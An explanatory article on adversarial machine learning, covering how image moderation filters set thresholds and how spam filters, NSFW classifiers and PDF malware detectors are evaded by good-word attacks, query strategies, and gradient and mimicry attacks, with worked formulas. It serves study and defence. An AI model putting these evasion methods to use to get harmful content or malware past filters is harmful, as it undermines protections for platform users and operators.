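# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and the security of web filters

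## Filters, classifiers and the attackers they face

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Two groups of researchers described such inputs in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied how easily an attacker could get malicious PDF files past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep image classifiers had learned, and found that they could make the networks misname a picture by changing it too little for a person to notice. The literature has since grown considerably. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

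The weakness matters most where somebody gains from the mistake, so filters are the obvious place to look for harm. A filter here means a system that automatically blocks, flags or passes content. Spam filters are the oldest example. Others look for malicious files, phishing pages (copies of a login page that steal passwords), advertisements, or unsafe images, mostly of nudity and violence. Each has an opponent who wants the content to get through, but only the ad blocker's opponent is usually a lawful business.

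### From pixels to a decision

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a discussion site, which must either publish or block it. The site runs Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, a free model that sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). The model had about 6.2 million downloads in one month.

The software treats the photograph as a list of numbers. It first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 150,528 entries. The model divides this grid into 196 square patches, runs them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs one number for each of its two classes, "nsfw" and "normal". If "nsfw" gets 1.2 and "normal" gets −1.0, the gap between them is 2.2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), turns the gap into a score between 0 and 1, which in this example is 0.90.

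A score is not yet a decision. For that, somebody has to choose a threshold. Falconsai's sample code simply picks the class with the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so the site blocks the photograph. A site with a threshold of 0.95 would publish the same photograph with the same score. The inputs at which the decision flips form the decision boundary, and the attacks in the following sections are all ways of getting an input across it. (Biggio and colleagues use a scale on which the threshold is zero. They call the score the discriminant function and write it g(x). The gap of 2.2 is a score of that kind.)

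A model that does this sorting is called a classifier. Commercial classifiers differ in how much they reveal about their scores. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes three image filters now on sale. OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no flag and confidence scores, Amazon's returns labels with confidence scores, and Google's rates each category of content on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon's leaves out any label below 50 percent confidence unless the customer sets a different threshold, according to the *ModerationLabel* page of AWS's technical documentation.

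Many newer filters are general-purpose models put to work as classifiers, and one might expect the score and threshold to disappear. They don't. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, gave a language model that accepts images a written safety policy and asked it whether a picture violates the policy. The team ignores the wording of the reply and reads off the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Leaving aside two tuning constants, the score is

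P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75, and the customer again picks the threshold.

### Where to put the threshold

A classifier can fail in two directions. A false negative is harmful content that passes, and a false positive is harmless content that the filter blocks. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from the British communications regulator, defines the matching rates: the false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the filter blocks. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

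Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The figures below are invented and describe a site that receives 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless images.

| Threshold | Harmful images that pass | Harmless images blocked | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 | 97.9% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 99.5% |

Changing the setting from 0.2 to 0.8 blocks 980 fewer harmless images and lets through 28 more harmful ones. Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is a poor guide to a filter's worth. It is highest at the setting that lets through the most harmful images, because nearly all the images are harmless and letting those through counts as correct.

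Real filters face the same trade-off between catching harmful images and letting harmless ones through. *MONET* (2026) describes a large open collection of captioned images for training image generators, filtered by classifiers that discarded every image above a certain score. The cut-off was deliberately cautious, so the images just above it included many sculptures and paintings. The ShieldGemma Team found a more extreme case on its own benchmark of roughly 500 images per type of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but only 40 percent of the images it flagged were violent. Given the mix of images in the test, this means it wrongly flagged about 70 percent of the non-violent ones. ShieldGemma 2 missed about a tenth of the violent images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. A filter that blocks most harmless images is useless, but the ranking of the two models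 deserves some suspicion because Google built the benchmark and tuned the threshold for its own model.

No single threshold is right for every site. In *open nsfw*, the notes to an early image filter from Yahoo, Mahadeokar, Farfade and colleagues (2016) described scores under 0.2 as probably safe and scores over 0.8 as probably unsafe, and told developers to choose their own cut-off by testing on images typical of their site. A lower threshold makes evasion harder, because an image that starts at 0.90 has to lose much more of its score to get under 0.2 than to get under 0.8, but it also blocks more harmless images from honest users.

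### What test accuracy assumes

The model learns what "nsfw" looks like from images that people have collected and labelled, rather than from written rules. A training program runs each image through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal constants) to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Falconsai started with a model that already handled general image recognition and trained it further on about 80,000 labelled pictures.

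Developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. Falconsai reports an accuracy of 98.04 percent. The running time and speed it gives imply a test set of about 16,000 images, so the model misclassified about 314.

That figure is a forecast, and it assumes that the pictures users upload next year will resemble the ones in the test. More exactly, it assumes that training, test and future images are all random draws from the same distribution. This is reasonable for many tasks, such as recognizing cats, which don't change their appearance in response to a classifier. But Biggio and colleagues point out that in spam filtering or malware detection, an intelligent opponent chooses the inputs in response to the filter. The usual accuracy test is then a poor guide to how well the filter will work, because it measures performance on content that nobody designed to beat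 this particular model.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that around 2005 spammers started putting their messages inside attached pictures, which left text classifiers with no text to score. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures and with stored fingerprints of known spam pictures. Spammers then covered their pictures with random noise, and filter makers trained classifiers on the visual features of spam images. At any point, a classifier with excellent test accuracy could have faced a new spam technique the next month.

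In its draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), Ofcom proposes judging detectors of terrorism and child abuse content on their false positive rate, how well their test data probe unfamiliar material, and how they respond to adversarial attacks. A product would need 80 points out of 100 for its performance measurements but only 40 on the objective that covers attacks, provided its overall robustness average reached 60.

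### Matching against known images

The fingerprints in the spam story are used in hash matching, which is easy to confuse with classification because websites often use both. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. A site keeps a database of hashes of images that people have already judged illegal or unwanted, computes the hash of each upload, and looks for a match.

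Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* distinguishes two kinds of hash. Cryptographic hashes match only when two files are identical, so changing a single pixel defeats them. Perceptual hashes, such as those from the widely used program PhotoDNA, are similar for pictures that look similar, so they can still match after some editing. Perceptual matching still produces errors, and Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* tells services to look for illegal images that their hash matching was set up to catch but missed.

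Hash matching cannot recognise a harmful picture that nobody has recorded before. That takes a classifier, which is why Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of November 16, recommends hash matching for known child abuse images and, as a separate measure, technology that detects previously unidentified ones. A classifier can recognise new images because it generalises beyond its training examples, and adversarial examples exploit the cases where it generalises badly.

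### Gradients and the size of a change

An attacker with 150,528 numbers to play with needs to know which ones to change. Three are enough to show the method. Take an image of three grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.8)

Take also the simplest sort of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

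g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ − 3

The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 3.2 − 3 = 1.1. With the threshold at zero, the filter blocks the image.

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights, here (2, −1, 4). Brightening the first pixel raises the score, brightening the third raises it twice as fast, and brightening the second lowers it. An attacker wants to lower the score, so they darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. Changing the pixels by (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2) lowers the score by 1.3 to −0.2, so the image passes.

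Those three changes together are the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm, and three norms are in common use:

- L1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.2.

The best attack makes a few large changes under an L1 budget and many small ones under an L-infinity limit. An attacker with an L1 budget of 0.5 should use all of it on the third pixel, which has the largest weight, and so lower the score by 2.0. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 should change all three pixels by the full 0.2, since leaving any of them alone gains nothing, and so lower the score by 1.4.

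A neural network's gradient differs from one image to the next, so an attacker can rely on it only for small steps. Finding it still takes little computation. The attacker runs nearly the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether adversarial examples threaten a real filter depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which a threat model specifies.

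Nearly everyone who faces a filter wants a false negative. Biggio and colleagues add that if an input only just crosses the boundary, the operator can catch it by shifting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as possible within whatever limits apply.

An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges between two extremes. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. They consider black-box attacks more practical and value white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. Biggio and Roli object that even a black-box attacker always knows something. Anyone who attacks an image filter knows that its inputs are pixels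 and what the filter is for, and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures its makers trained it on.

In practice, whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on how the site obtained its filter. Anybody can download Falconsai's model, so a site that uses it unmodified is open to white-box attack by anyone who works out which model it runs. Amazon keeps its model secret, but an attacker can become a customer and read the confidence scores. OpenAI's image filter is free to use. Someone who just uploads pictures to a site learns only whether each one appeared.

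An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model and its training data alone, while a poisoning attack corrupts the training data to produce a flawed model. Even in evasion, the attacker is limited in what they can change, because malicious code must still run and a spam message must still make sense to its reader. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, only add to it.

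Laboratory studies usually represent such constraints by capping one of the norms. This makes experiments comparable, but real attackers don't have to respect the cap. Inverting the colours of the three-pixel image gives (0.4, 0.7, 0.2). The L1 norm of this perturbation is 1.2, more than twice that of the careful one above, and it lowers the score to −2.1 without the attacker needing a gradient. Alecci and colleagues include colour inversion among their attacks on commercial filters because people can still recognise what an inverted picture shows. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a more natural limit in spam filtering is the number of words the spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning.

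## Evading linear spam filters, 2004 to 2012

The standard statistical spam filter of the early 2000s was a linear classifier, like the three-pixel one above but with words in place of pixels. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and a constant, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Suppose "pills" has a weight of +2.0, "free" has +1.2, and the constant is −1.5. A message containing both words scores

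2.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 1.7

and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", which has a weight of −1.1, and "regards", which has −0.8. The score falls to −0.2 and the message passes, although it still advertises free pills.

The usual way to set the weights was a method called naive Bayes, which counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail:

weight = ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

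A weight of +2.0 means that "pills" is about 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and −1.1 means that "meeting" is about three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The constant reflects the share of mail that is spam and where the operator set the threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, so "meeting" lowers the spam score by the same amount in an advertisement for pills as in a note from a colleague.

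A spammer can get past the filter with the fewest changes by starting with the features that have the largest weights. Misspelling "pills" so that the filter no longer recognises it lowers the score by 2.0, which is enough without any other change. But someone who sells pills may want to keep the word, so the spammer also has to weigh how much each change lowers the score against how much it weakens the sales pitch. Extra words at the bottom of an email weaken it very little. Adding words that a filter associates with legitimate mail became known as a good-word attack.

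### Finding the good words

The attack needs a list of good words, and early defenders of these filters doubted that spammers could get one. Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of their friends and the jargon of their job, which spammers have no way of knowing. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that there were only two ways past such a filter, more good words or fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, and his filtering rate was still over 99.7 percent.

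At a conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tested whether added words could get spam past a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he first added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. He then included a web bug in each message, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message, so the sender learns that it arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the messages that had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

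No spammer would send 10,000 messages to reach one mailbox, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images cuts off the feedback. A member of a programmers' mailing list suggested taking words from the target's own web pages and public posts instead. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this, and that around 40 percent of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). A recipient's vocabulary was therefore less private than Paul Graham had supposed. The words worked less well than those Graham-Cumming had found through feedback, but collecting them took no test messages.

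Many people also share a filter with their whole organisation, which makes it easier to justify the effort of an attack. Wittel and Wu made this point in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* and tested adding common English words to spam, which requires no research into the recipient. They produced 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common words added. The filter SpamBayes classified 943 of them as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but provides little evidence of how often it would, since all the versions came from one message. Graham-Cumming adds that critics objected to the test emails' minimal headers, because real filters rely heavily on header information.

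### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who had full knowledge of it, and asked what each side should do. In the simplest version, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam that passed and lost one point for every word added. The filter gained one point for each correct decision and lost one point for each spam it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment.

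The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. Computing one is generally intractable for a filter with many features, so Dalvi and colleagues had the filter and the spammer take turns. The filter learned from ordinary mail, the spammer worked out the smallest change that would get each message past it, and the filter then adapted to that spammer.

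The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one 164.

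The adapted filter accounts for the original messages that a spammer could have altered to produce the one it receives. If a message scores just under the spam threshold, and removing one of its good words would put it over, it may be disguised spam, because a spammer who always makes the smallest change that gets past the filter would produce such a message. The filter therefore adds the probability of each possible original to its estimate that the message is spam.

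The recovery from 481 misses to 93 is less impressive than it looks, because the spammer in this round knew everything about the old filter and nothing about the new one. A spammer who suspected the change could add a few spare words, so that removing any single one would not cause the filter to catch the message again. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter each time. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Good words that spammers had overused became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and then they became good words again.

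### Counting the queries

Real spammers can't read a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts with the spam they want to send and one legitimate message that passes. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages, or queries, the attacker needs to find a version of the spam that passes with close to the fewest possible changes.

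Their method treats the legitimate message as a heavily edited version of the spam. The attacker undoes the edits one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes the filter. The attacker also looks for single new edits that can each replace two old ones, and stops when neither step shortens the list of edits.

Lowd and Meek proved that the final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible list, provided every edit carries the same penalty. If a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful edit would have to help more than the two least helpful edits in the current list combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, whereas trying every combination would take exponentially many. For continuous features, like the brightness of a pixel, they proved that an attacker can get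 as close to the minimum penalty as they like. The attacker estimates the weights, then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. Unlike naive Bayes, maximum entropy sets its weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, successful runs against naive Bayes changed a median of 23 words and took a median of 261,000 queries. Against maximum entropy, the medians were 10 words and 119,000 queries. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 respectively, but required a few more changes. These medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16 percent of those against naive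 Bayes and 28 percent of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that the attacker would probably succeed in these cases by starting again from a different pair of messages.

That is a lot of queries for disguising one message. A list of good words is a better investment because the spammer can use it again and again. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many added words would get half of all currently blocked spam past the same kinds of filter:

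| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searching for the best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

To find good words by query, the attacker first writes a message that the filter only just blocks. They add one dictionary word at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good one. They then use further queries to compare the good words and find those with the most weight in the filter.

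The attack without queries is weaker than the top row suggests, because a spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which word list to use. The attack picks words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam, and Lowd and Meek tried four collections of English text. The figure of 112 comes from Reuters news articles, but a spammer using the Reuters list would have needed 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. The figure of 149 comes from posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them.

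Whether 60,000 queries are too many depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider that uses one filter for everybody is therefore the most attractive target.

### Text inside pictures

All these calculations assume that the spammer changes words the filter can read. In 2005, spammers began sending image spam, which puts the text in an attached picture where the filter cannot read it. In the example at the start of this section, a message with no recognisable words scores −1.5, the constant alone, and passes.

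Biggio and Roli date most image spam to 2006 and 2007. Text recognition let filters read "pills" in an image and give the word its weight of +2.0 again, and hashing caught images that the filter had seen before. Spammers responded to both by adding visual noise, which was easy to do, gave every copy a different cryptographic hash and made the letters hard for software to read. Biggio and Roli note that it looked much like the noise in CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Image spam has since declined, though they don't say how much of the decline was due to the visual classifiers that filter makers tried next.

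Spammers could get around the features a filter used without querying it or knowing any of its weights. Lowd and Meek's counts don't cover such attacks, because they measure what it takes to beat a filter on the features it uses. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should work out likely attacks and simulate them before releasing a filter, instead of waiting for spammers to attack.

### Sorting the attacks

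By this time the vocabulary had become confusing. Graham-Cumming's 2006 article uses "poisoning" for good-word attacks and also for an attack with the opposite aim, in which spam full of ordinary words is sent so that a filter that learns from it starts to block legitimate mail. He cites an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which such messages reduced a filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that were spam) from 84 to 67 percent.

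Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published a classification in 2006 that separates the two. It describes an attack by three properties:

- **Influence.** A causative attack is what researchers now usually call poisoning, and an exploratory attack is what they call evasion.
- **Violation.** An attack on integrity gets harmful content through. An attack on availability causes so many errors that the filter becomes useless to its owner.
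- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns particular messages or users, while an indiscriminate one will take whatever it can get.

A good-word attack is exploratory and violates integrity, while the trick that Stern, Mason and Shepherd studied is causative and violates availability. The distinction matters because a defence against one may not stop the other. Checking the training data for tampering doesn't stop a spammer from adding "meeting" to a message, and hiding the filter's decisions from senders doesn't protect its training data from corruption. Barreno and colleagues later used the classification to guide attacks on SpamBayes.

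### Spreading the weight

An early remedy for good-word attacks was to give each word less weight. Suppose the filter spreads the combined weight of −1.9 for "meeting" and "regards" over ten words, at −0.19 each. Adding two of these words lowers the score only from 1.7 to 1.32, and the spammer needs nine to get through.

Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter shows why spreading weight across more words might help. Without an attack, it missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but adding nine well-chosen words was enough to evade it, while naive Bayes took 29. Some of its accuracy came from a few heavily weighted words. Its most effective good word provided 63 percent of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes.

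Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, which spread the weight over more words. Attackers could still evade the filter by adding good words, but they needed 60 to 100 percent more of them and up to three times as many queries. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail. They had more success with frequent retraining.

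### The hope placed in nonlinear models

A linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so a good-word list that works on one spam message is useful for all of them. A nonlinear model can give a word a different effect depending on the rest of the message. The attacker therefore seems unable to compile such a list, and some researchers came to believe that nonlinear models were much harder to evade.

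Malicious PDF files gave the belief its most striking support. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) explains that PDFs were the most dangerous file type for spreading malware between 2010 and 2014, and that they are easy to alter. A PDF reader opens only the objects listed in the file's internal index, so an attacker can add others that the reader ignores. If the detector takes these additions into account, they can serve the same purpose as good words in an email.

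In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) built a detector that classifies PDFs by their structure and evaluated it on about 600,000 files. Their strongest evasion succeeded against a nonlinear model on 0.025 percent of the malicious files.

The attack was built for linear models and can fail against nonlinear ones. A nonlinear spam filter might, for example, ignore "meeting" and "regards" whenever a message mentions "pills". The two words that beat the linear filter would then have no effect, and the score would stay at 1.7. The same filter could normally raise the score by 0.3 for "prescription" but lower it by 2.0 in messages that mention "pills", because the two words often appear together in genuine mail from pharmacies. Adding "prescription" would then bring the score down to −0.3, and the message would pass. An attacker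 who ranks words by a single weight would never try "prescription", since it raises the score in most messages.

The linear attack would never evade this filter, but adding one word would. A success rate of 0.025 percent therefore shows only that one way of choosing changes rarely worked, and other changes just as small might have worked. To find out, an attacker has to search the nonlinear model itself, as Biggio and colleagues did the same year by following its gradient.

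## Biggio et al. (2013): gradient attacks on digit images and PDF malware detectors

Biggio and colleagues built an attack that works on any model whose score has a gradient, and tried it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. A nonlinear model's gradient changes with the input, so the attack computes the gradient for the current input, makes a small change, and computes the gradient again for the altered input.

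### Minimising the score

The attacker starts with a malicious input x₀ that the model detects, and looks for the altered input x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here g(x) is the score, and the model classifies anything above zero as malicious. The distance d measures the size of the perturbation, for example by its L1 norm, and d_max is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make.

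The attacker wants the lowest score within that limit, and keeps going even after the score drops below zero. Szegedy and colleagues, working with photographs, looked for the smallest change that fools a model. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker would rather change the input as much as the limit allows, to be surer of evading the model.

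The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the input a fixed distance in the opposite direction, which should lower the score.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x₀, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is called projection.
4. Stop if the last step lowered the score by less than a small number ε. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

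(The published algorithm subtracts the two scores in step 4 in the wrong order. Taken literally, it would end the search after the first step that worked.)

Keyword counts in a PDF are whole numbers, so the attacker can't move a fraction of the way along the gradient. Instead, the attack considers every input one change away and picks the one whose change lines up best with the downhill direction.

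Even an attacker with full knowledge of the model can fail, because the search proceeds by small changes and may stop where none of them lowers the score much, even though the score is still above zero.

### Three gradients

For a linear model, g(x) = w·x + b, and the gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes of training examples. The linear version has the same kind of score as any other linear model. The nonlinear version compares the input with certain training examples that it has stored, called support vectors:

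g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

In this sum, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, and αᵢ is a weight that training sets. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. A popular choice is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The larger γ is, the faster it falls. The gradient is

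∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (x − xᵢ)

The attacker moves against the gradient, so each malicious example pushes the input away and each harmless one pulls it closer. Examples very far from the input have almost no effect.

The third model is a neural network with one layer of units between input and output. Each unit adds up the features with its own weights and passes the total through S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output does the same with the units' values:

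uₖ = S(Σ vₖⱼ xⱼ + bₖ)

g(x) = S(Σ wₖ uₖ + b)

By the chain rule, the gradient for feature i is

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σ wₖ uₖ(1 − uₖ) vₖᵢ

The first factor, g(1 − g), measures how responsive the output is. The weight of unit k in the output is wₖ, and uₖ(1 − uₖ) measures how responsive that unit currently is. The last factor, vₖᵢ, is the weight of feature i in unit k.

### Where descent stalls

That front factor hinders the attacker when the network is confident. It is 0.25 when the network's output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. If the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, small changes to the file therefore hardly affect the output. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps the same size, but the score still barely changes, so step 4 ends the search.

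The score of an SVM with an RBF kernel is nearly flat far from its training examples. Suppose a detector counts a single keyword and has two stored examples, a malicious file with 5 occurrences and a harmless one with 30. Let both weights be 1, γ = 0.1, b = 0.2 and ε = 0.001. A malicious file with 6 occurrences scores 1.105. As the attacker adds keywords, the file moves away from the malicious example and its score drops quickly at first. At 15 occurrences the score is 0.200, and the search stops because the last keyword lowered it by less than ε. The file is still blocked. A file with 30 occurrences would score −0.8, but at 15 the harmless example is too far away to noticeably affect the gradient.

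Biggio and colleagues' remedy is to reward the attack for approaching files that the attacker knows to be harmless. Instead of g alone, the attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n harmless samples. The second part is the mimicry term. It estimates how common harmless files are in the neighbourhood of x, λ sets how much that matters, and h sets how far away a harmless file can be and still exert a pull. With λ = 1 and h = 10, and the harmless file as the only sample, the example becomes:

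| Occurrences of the keyword | Score g | Mimicry term | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.105 | −0.091 | 1.014 |
| 15 | 0.200 | −0.223 | −0.023 |
| 26 | −0.002 | −0.670 | −0.672 |
| 30 | −0.800 | −1.000 | −1.800 |

After 15 occurrences, g is flat, but F still falls by more than 0.02 with each added keyword, so the search continues and the file passes at 26.

A mimicry attack doesn't lower the detector's score by the most direct route, so it may need more changes to reach the same score. It is worth using only when plain gradient descent gets stuck, which depends on the shape of the decision boundary. If the boundary tightly encloses the malicious examples, the attacker can evade detection by moving a sample out in any direction. If it tightly encloses the harmless examples, the attacker has to make the sample resemble them. Biggio and colleagues thought the second kind of detector would be safer,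 because a malicious file must contain a working exploit and can't always look harmless. They also expected it to block more harmless files.

### A 3 that passes for a 7

The digit experiment mainly illustrates what the attack does. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then altered an image of a 3 to make the model classify it as a 7. The attacker knew the model completely and could change the brightness by 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. Each step used 10 levels, so the attack could run for 500 steps.

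Without mimicry, the score fell quickly and the model misclassified the image, but even after 500 steps the image looked only slightly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The changes are visible in both versions. The result without mimicry shows that the model can confidently classify an image as a 7 because it has become unlike the 3s in the training data, even if it doesn't look much like a 7.

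Biggio and Roli later described these images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear models, but the 2013 paper gives the kernel as linear. The digit experiment therefore provides no evidence about nonlinear models, so only the PDF experiment can show whether they are harder to evade.

### Adding keywords to PDF files

For the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 harmless files from the web. They trained the detectors on a random half, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over five such splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a PDF, such as /OpenAction, which triggers an action when the file opens.

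The PDF format allows anyone to append a new version of a file with extra objects. Because the attack only added content, it could not lower any keyword count. d_max was the number of keywords the attacker could add, and it ranged from 0 to 50.

Biggio and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 0.5 percent and plotted the false negative rate against d_max, producing what is called a security evaluation curve. The point where d_max is zero is the ordinary accuracy test, and a slower rise means a more secure model. Biggio and Roli point out that the model with the better score on unaltered inputs can have the steeper curve, so a buyer who expects attacks might sensibly choose the less accurate one. The curves in this experiment are rough because half of the data contains only about 250 harmless files. A false positive rate of 0.5 percent therefore corresponds to about one file, and a single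 odd document could shift the threshold.

The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file once the attacker could add 5 to 10 keywords. Its gradient is the same for every input, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized. This keyword marks a file arranged for quick viewing over the web, and there is rarely a reason for it to appear more than once in a PDF. Repeating it would not have helped the attacker against a detector that recorded only whether each keyword was present.

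The SVM with an RBF kernel was somewhat more secure, but it also missed more files as the attacker added keywords, which weakened the case that nonlinearity protects a detector. Neural networks looked much more robust. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the score, where gradient descent stopped after a few steps for most of the malicious files.

They then repeated the attack with mimicry, with λ = 500, h = 10 and the 50 nearest harmless files. Many more malicious files got past the networks and the RBF model with γ = 1. The linear SVM became harder to evade, because descent had already worked well against it and mimicry only made the path longer.

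Much of the networks' apparent robustness therefore came from a weakness in the first attack. An attacker who knows the network could probably have avoided part of this weakness more easily by minimising the sum inside the final S instead of the output. S always increases with its input, so lowering the sum also lowers the output, and the factor g(1 − g) disappears from the gradient. The hidden units can still saturate, which makes the gradient small.

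A security evaluation curve measures how well one attack did, and a better attack can only make the classifier's results worse. Biggio and Roli value the curves because they support worst-case statements that performance drops by no more than a given amount as long as the change is no larger than a given size. The networks' first curve would have supported such a statement, but the second showed it to be false.

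### Attacking a copy of the detector

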